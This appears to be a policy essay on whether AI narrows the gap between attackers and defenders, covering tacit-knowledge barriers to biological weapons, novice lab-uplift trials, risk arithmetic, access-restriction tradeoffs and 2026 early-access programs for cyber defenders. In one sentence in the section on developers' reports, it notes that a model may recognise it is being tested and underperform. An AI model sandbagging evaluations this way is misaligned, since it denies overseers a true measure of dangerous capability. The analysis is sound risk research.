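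Secrecy makes learning harder. A company can let its engineers visit each other and talk about what went wrong, but a covert program has to keep its people apart so that one informer can't expose everyone. Even the prospect of an inspection has led programs to stop work, move equipment or destroy records.

Experts can underestimate all this because they no longer notice what they know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages one by one. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and he concluded that it wasn't so simple.

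Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, made the best-known attempt by a group without state backing to develop chemical and biological weapons. It carried out deadly attacks with a nerve agent in the 1990s, but its biological program failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes research, led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that drew on interviews with members, some of them on death row. Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failure of the cult's complex engineering to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. A chatbot might have corrected a technician's mistakes, but it probably wouldn't have fixed the cult's poor leadership.

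These histories are few and old, and they would not include a program that nobody discovered. Aum's chemical attacks also show that a badly run group can still kill people.

### Which armed groups take up new methods?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has a more general explanation of why some military innovations spread quickly and others don't. In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organization has to change to use it. Rich organizations are the first to adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing routines. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, money matters little, and organizations with fixed habits struggle to adopt it.

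Horowitz tested the theory on suicide attacks in a 2010 article, *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*. Such attacks need little money but require a group to recruit and train people differently and to accept losing them. He examined 233 armed groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Newer groups were more likely to have adopted the method. Among religious groups, the estimated probability was 50 to 60 percent for those up to five years old and 27 percent for those aged fifteen. Several prominent older groups, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it.

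Connections with other groups mattered too. Al Qaeda already had money, weapons and committed members, but it lacked the tacit knowledge. It got that in the 1990s by sending people to learn from Hezbollah, despite religious differences between the two.

In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute the finding about age. They point out that Horowitz counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had broken up long before. His youngest groups were therefore the most recently founded ones, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the method was famous. Some of them may have formed to use it. Horowitz also assumed that every group had a reason to adopt the method. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how heavily armored each group's enemy was, as a proxy for that reason, the effect of age was no longer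 statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis.

Their criticism is convincing about age, but it doesn't refute the broader theory. They agree that organizational obstacles slow many military innovations, including drones. Their point about motive also applies to AI, since a group that hasn't used AI to build a weapon may be unable to, or may prefer the weapons it has.

Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He expected software to spread easily once somebody had written it, and commercial technologies to spread faster than purely military ones. But he thought armed forces would still have to reorganize to benefit. Britain's navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested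 in battleships, learned to use the carrier as a weapon in its own right.

On this theory, AI should spread fastest where users need little beyond the software, as with packaged tools for cyberattacks. A biological weapons program also needs a working organization, and the model is much easier to get than that. Only an experiment, not the theory, can show whether an AI model could teach a group the skills that once had to come from experienced people.

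### What happened when beginners tried

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But a person can answer such questions without handling any equipment.

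The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In most earlier studies, participants looked up information or wrote plans, and the few laboratory studies were brief or had ten participants or fewer. This trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. An association of AI companies helped pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

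Participants worked on harmless tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. They had to find out for themselves what to do and which supplies to use. The table compares how many people completed the three core tasks with the researchers' assumptions and outside forecasters' predictions. The last row shows the result for one of those tasks, keeping a cell culture alive.

| | With AI | Internet only |
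|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Cell culture, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost everyone in the trial failed, with or without AI, so it provides little evidence about how much AI changed their chances. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time.

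Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. But the AI group got further in 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which suggests that AI helped somewhat.

Between the second week and the last, participants who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands.

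The trial was easier than a real weapons program in important ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials or hide what they were doing, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for help, and had just four hours of training in using AI. A determined person could take longer and practice more.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' clumsiness can't explain all the failures. The 2026 models they tested were more accurate. A repeat of the trial might therefore have a different result, though nobody yet knows whether beginners could carry out good advice any better than bad advice.

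Developers' own reports don't fill this gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned a hypothetical weapon with either Reflection's new model or Kimi K3, which was already available. This comparison measures what one more release adds, not what AI adds as a whole. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection says its laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

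Other companies' reports are hard to compare because each company runs its own tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compiled their results in July, calls the evidence of biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than three-quarters of human experts on one test, which the company called a necessary but not sufficient early indicator of a dangerous capability. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and perform worse than it could, which would make a low score falsely reassuring.

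### Is AI replacing practical skill?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the old obstacles will last. She argues that however good an AI model's instructions are, a beginner can't tell which of them are wrong or how to adapt them to a different laboratory. An expert can, but still has to test them by experiment. She also objects that most assessments look only at the first stage of a program, although a biological agent is not yet a weapon and each later stage needs different skills.

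Others think people trust these obstacles too much. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, because AI models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience call inexperience a weak security strategy. The Belfer Center at Harvard also expects AI to substitute for know-how that used to take decades to acquire.

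The laboratory trial provides some evidence for both sides. Keeping cells alive takes careful handling and judgment by eye, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult, but more than half of those without AI managed it within eight weeks. Some tacit knowledge is evidently easier to acquire than people assume. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even though conditions were far more comfortable than a secret program could offer.

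AI is also getting better at interpreting lab results, which used to require a trained person. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and unclear images. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but still had weaknesses. An assistant that can identify why an experiment failed would help a beginner more than one that can only describe the method.

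A weapons program that lacks hands-on skill might use machines or outside workers instead. Vogel's *AI and Bio Threat Assessments* mentions concern about automated laboratories that customers could one day use remotely. Contract services might also supply skill, as Detroit Edison supplied engineering to factories that had none. But these suppliers can check their customers, keep records and refuse orders, so buying skill from them exposes a secret program to people it doesn't control.

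The need for hands-on laboratory skill probably delays weapons less than the Soviet experience suggests, and the delay is likely to shrink as AI advice improves. Organizational problems are harder to overcome, because advice does little about distrust, secrecy or a bad leader. AI could still reduce these problems indirectly by making groups smaller. If three people could do what once took thirty, the group would have far fewer secrets to keep from its own members, though no trial has tested this.

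Trials with beginners also don't measure how much AI helps people who already have training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that a biologist would have a shorter learning curve than a novice, and Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful questions. AI might therefore help trained people more, though there are fewer of them.

### Why one success matters more than average adoption

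One successful biological attack could be a catastrophe even if every other group failed. If n groups try in a year and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack in a given year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack that year is about 4.9 percent. If AI doubles each group's chance to 0.2 percent, the total rises to about 9.5 percent, even though 998 out of 1,000 attempts would still fail and a survey of such groups would find almost nobody using AI effectively. These numbers are invented, but they show why an uncertain estimate is less reassuring here than it would be for office software. If a trial can't rule out that AI doubles each group's chance of success, the total risk could nearly double.

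AI could have the same effect without making anyone more capable. If it led 100 groups to try instead of 50, each with the original 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would again be about 9.5 percent. This is plausible, since people with AI in the laboratory trial were more likely to start tasks.

Success in a laboratory doesn't translate directly into attacks, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they expected other obstacles to remain.

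For the timing gap, the date of harm is therefore the date of the first large successful attack, because a weapon that kills thousands of people has a widespread effect the first time it is used.

### How long does protection take?

Protecting people against disease is also slow, and AI speeds up only parts of it. A model may help design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery still take time. COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but it still took about 11 months from January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to December, when Western regulators authorized the first vaccines.

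Disease surveillance needs a different kind of preparation. Software can search for unusual patterns only if clinics collect samples, laboratories test them and somebody passes on the results. An official then needs the authority to act on a warning that may be false. A better AI model also wouldn't change which agency is responsible for what. In the United States, the health department leads the response to pandemics, the Defense Department deals with biological weapons and the Agriculture Department protects crops and livestock. According to War on the Rocks, nobody combines their work into one strategy.

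Attackers and defenders may both need years, but they don't start at the same time. Suppose a group secretly spends six years preparing an attack, and defenders need 11 months to produce a vaccine once they have identified the disease. Although the defenders are much faster, people go unprotected for 11 months because work on the vaccine can't start until the attackers have finished. Surveillance that identified the outbreak four weeks sooner would bring the vaccine forward by four weeks.

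Defenders can shorten the 11 months only by doing some of the work beforehand, such as building factories and training laboratory staff. Unlike the attackers, they can do this openly and learn from each other. They can also practice on natural outbreaks, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers much more likely than bioterrorism.

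## What would narrow the gap, and at what cost?

Giving defenders a new capability before attackers can get it probably narrows the gap at the lowest cost. AI developers tried this in 2026 with models good at hacking. Large software companies, which had staff to repair what the models found, seem to have gained much more from it than volunteer programmers. Holding a model back from everybody costs more and achieves little unless defenders use the delay to prepare.

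Policies act on different stages between a capability and its effects. A developer can delay harmful users' access by vetting customers or releasing a model later. A government can speed up defenders by arranging early access for them, or by paying for the staff and test systems they need. Beneficial users such as clinics mostly need help building complements, much as Detroit Edison helped factories by offering them free engineering.

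Delaying a model's release for everyone leaves the timing gap unchanged. Suppose a model's harms would arrive in month 6 and its benefits in month 24, a gap of 18 months. If the developer releases the model six months later, they arrive in months 12 and 30, and the gap is still 18 months. To narrow it, a policy has to treat some users differently from others or change how quickly they adopt the model.

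### Restricting access

Developers can't reliably tell honest users from dishonest ones, so almost any restriction on misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose two ratios for judging it. The value ratio compares the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate use:

`value ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)`

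The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

`targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (average effect on a misuse / average effect on a use)`

If the product of the two is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost use.

Suppose a voice-imitation service has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, a misuse costs its victim $5,000, and a legitimate use is worth $2. The value ratio is 2.5. An identity check that stops 60 percent of misuses and 10 percent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 6, so the product of the two ratios is 15. For every 1,000 legitimate uses, the check prevents $3,000 of harm and blocks legitimate uses worth $200.

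A filter for fraudulent emails would do worse, because a personal email from a swindler can look like honest marketing. If the filter blocked 30 percent of both, its targetedness ratio would be 1. An order that cuts off all users also has a ratio of 1. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, a US directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model worldwide in 2026, so defenders lost access too. Such a ban makes sense only if misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good. Anderljung and Hazell think this is true of apps made to produce fake nude images of real people.

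They generally prefer measures that act later, when somebody knows more about what a user is doing. A bank that sees a suspicious payment has better evidence of fraud than a developer that sees a request for a friendly email. They favor restricting a capability when the harm could be severe, later measures wouldn't be enough and the restriction can be well targeted. One of their examples is software that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. Protecting a population from a new poison is hard, but a developer can withhold the most dangerous results and approve individual researchers who need them.

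### When is it better to wait?

The two ratios leave out time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology proves to have very harmful uses. Some sectors that have adopted it then can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how powerful the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

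In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

`gain from using it now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × loss in that case`

Waiting makes sense because the damage may be irreversible. If every sector could switch back immediately, each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the possible damage is larger than what the technology produces, faster improvement also makes that damage grow faster. A short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the possible damage is small, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

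In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster ever happens and, if it does, that it comes after 20 years on average. They also assume that the damage is one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

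The argument for these long delays provides little support for a short one. On the same assumptions, six months without a disaster would reduce the estimated chance of disaster only from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. People would learn almost nothing from waiting that long, so a six-month delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

The model also fits deliberate misuse poorly, because the damage it describes comes from the sectors that adopt the technology. A hospital that adopts AI more slowly doesn't slow down a swindler with his own account. The model is therefore a better argument for withholding a dangerous capability than for slowing lawful businesses in general. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a selective policy, in which sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and the most dangerous ones wait. They add that people may need to use a technology to learn its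 risks, and that faster adoption can be best if regulators can prevent misuse.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that making people pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. Liability could give software makers and banks a reason to prepare, because courts can make them pay. But it does little to deter an anonymous hacker abroad, and compensation is a poor remedy for a biological attack.

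Delay also postpones defenses. OpenAI objected to limiting strong hacking capabilities to a very small group, arguing that wider access for vetted defenders would let them move faster than attackers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in this argument because it was about to offer such access itself, but its competitor Anthropic, which had started with a small group, came to a similar view. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

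### Using the time before a capability spreads

No government can keep an AI capability scarce for long if the capability keeps getting cheaper. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that the best models cost more and more to build, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing center may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. The authorities would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

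Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when anyone can get one. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. During the buffer, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. She doesn't promise that this will work. The buffer may be too short, or a new technique may suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking. Artex had a similar effect in 2026, when it let attackers do more with older models. Copies kept spreading after its developer withdrew it, so a delay has to come before release.

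In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to decide how to use the time. Societal adaptation means measures that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it is widely available. The researchers sort these measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write personalized emails to a company's employees, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state.

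To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognize such emails, and let only a few people open the designs, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can store false designs among the real ones, so the foreign state can't rely on what it buys. None of these measures requires a better AI model than the criminal's.

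But adaptation can be slow even when a danger is well known. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. They recommend releasing advanced models in stages to give societies more time to adapt.

### Early access for defenders in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that many partners had already used the model for several weeks, and that more than 40 other organizations also received it. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

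OpenAI followed a month after the launch with a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*. A person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber rated it roughly equal to Anthropic's model, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already public, scored 40.7 in a US government test that Mosk cites, against 57.2 for Anthropic's model.

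In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If the new lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026, though AISI warned that its results didn't predict this.

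Attackers didn't have to wait for a model that matched the launch partners'. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that an open model released in August could use published fixes to build exploits before users received the fixes. AI-driven attacks had been rising since September, so the launch partners had a head start of about five months, the organizations that joined in June had about three, and most others had none.

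The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But open-source software often depends on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The table gives three counts of flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software.

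| What the count covers | Flaws | Known or marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers by May 22 | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| All flaws reported to maintainers by November 2 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| All findings by November 2, reported or not | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |

The November figures in the second row come from Anthropic (2026), and those in the last row from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, a security company, counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list, while Anthropic counted every patch it knew of. The last percentage is misleadingly low because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix. The true number of fixes may be higher, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without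 announcing it.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the results. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. The company's reason was that publishing a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers. VulnCheck later found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws.

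The large companies did better. Mosk compared them with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix reported ones. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two-thirds.

The share of flaws that were exploited fell because more flaws were disclosed, while the number exploited didn't change. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and later 14 out of 2,500, the share falls by 60 percent. The result is still reassuring, because attackers could have used the additional disclosures as a list of targets, and Mosk found no evidence that they did. He couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches.

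Selective access has drawbacks for those it leaves out. Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join, even though people in many countries use products from companies such as Huawei and Lenovo. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, didn't get the model either. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some companies without the model may therefore have benefited from extra human attention.

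### What a six-month delay saves and costs

Suppose that attackers learn to use a new hacking model 12 months before defenders do, and that each month of this lead costs victims $100 million. Once lawful users adopt the model, they gain $50 million a month from it. Suppose also that the developer gives the model to defenders immediately but releases it to everyone else six months later. These numbers are illustrative.

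| | Harm | Benefits forgone | Compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $1.2 billion | None | |
| Delay, defenders use all six months | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million better |
| Delay, defenders use half the time | $900 million | $300 million | No difference |
| Delay, defenders don't use the time | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $300 million worse |

If defenders use all six months of the delay, the attackers' lead shrinks from 12 months to six. If they do nothing, attackers and defenders both start six months later and the lead stays at 12 months. Postponing the harm by half a year is then worth only about $30 million to the victims, at an interest rate of 5 percent. Lawful users lose six months of benefits in either case.

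In general, the delay is worthwhile if

`months by which defenders catch up × monthly harm > months of delay × monthly benefit`

If a competitor released an equally capable model after one month, defenders would gain at most one month, worth $100 million. The delay would also cost lawful users less, about $50 million, because they could switch to the competitor's model. A developer can also reduce the cost to lawful users by giving vetted ones early access too. If vetted users accounted for half of the benefits, a full six-month delay would cost $150 million instead of $300 million.

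Defenders also have to prepare for models stronger than the one they are testing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows about 2.4-fold in six months.

### Paying for complements directly

The 2026 programs gave more help with finding flaws than with fixing them. Mosk reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Partners could also use the model to write patches, but someone still had to review and test them.

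About 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November had no known fix. If each took an engineer two days, about 40 engineers could fix them all in a year. A shared patching service could employ them and repair a program once for everyone who uses it. Anthropic has discussed expanding such work with other organizations, and it supports Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with reports. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic tries to agree with maintainers on a pace of reporting they can sustain and includes a draft patch when it has one.

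Businesses that control their own software can already patch flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these businesses fixing their own code, which meant they didn't need to coordinate with volunteers.

Secure defaults protect people who never install patches themselves. A manufacturer can ship a product that updates automatically and requires more than a password at login. Customers then don't need to know which flaws are dangerous, and the settings also protect them against flaws nobody has found yet.

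But these investments take years too. The 40 engineers in the example would have to learn hundreds of unfamiliar programs, and the maintainers who could teach them are already overloaded. Hiring the engineers from security firms would also be hard, since some firms were already turning away clients that autumn. Secure defaults spread only as customers replace old products. If routers last eight years and owners replace an eighth of them each year, a better default reaches half of all routers after four years.

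The same delay is a reason to start early, since these investments would also help against later models. Suppose a $1 billion program takes three years to build and then lets defenders catch up three months sooner with every new model. If one new model comes out each year and causes $100 million of harm a month until defenders catch up, the program would save $300 million a year and recover its cost a little over six years after it began. It would save nothing for the first three years, so defenders would still need early access to new models in the meantime.
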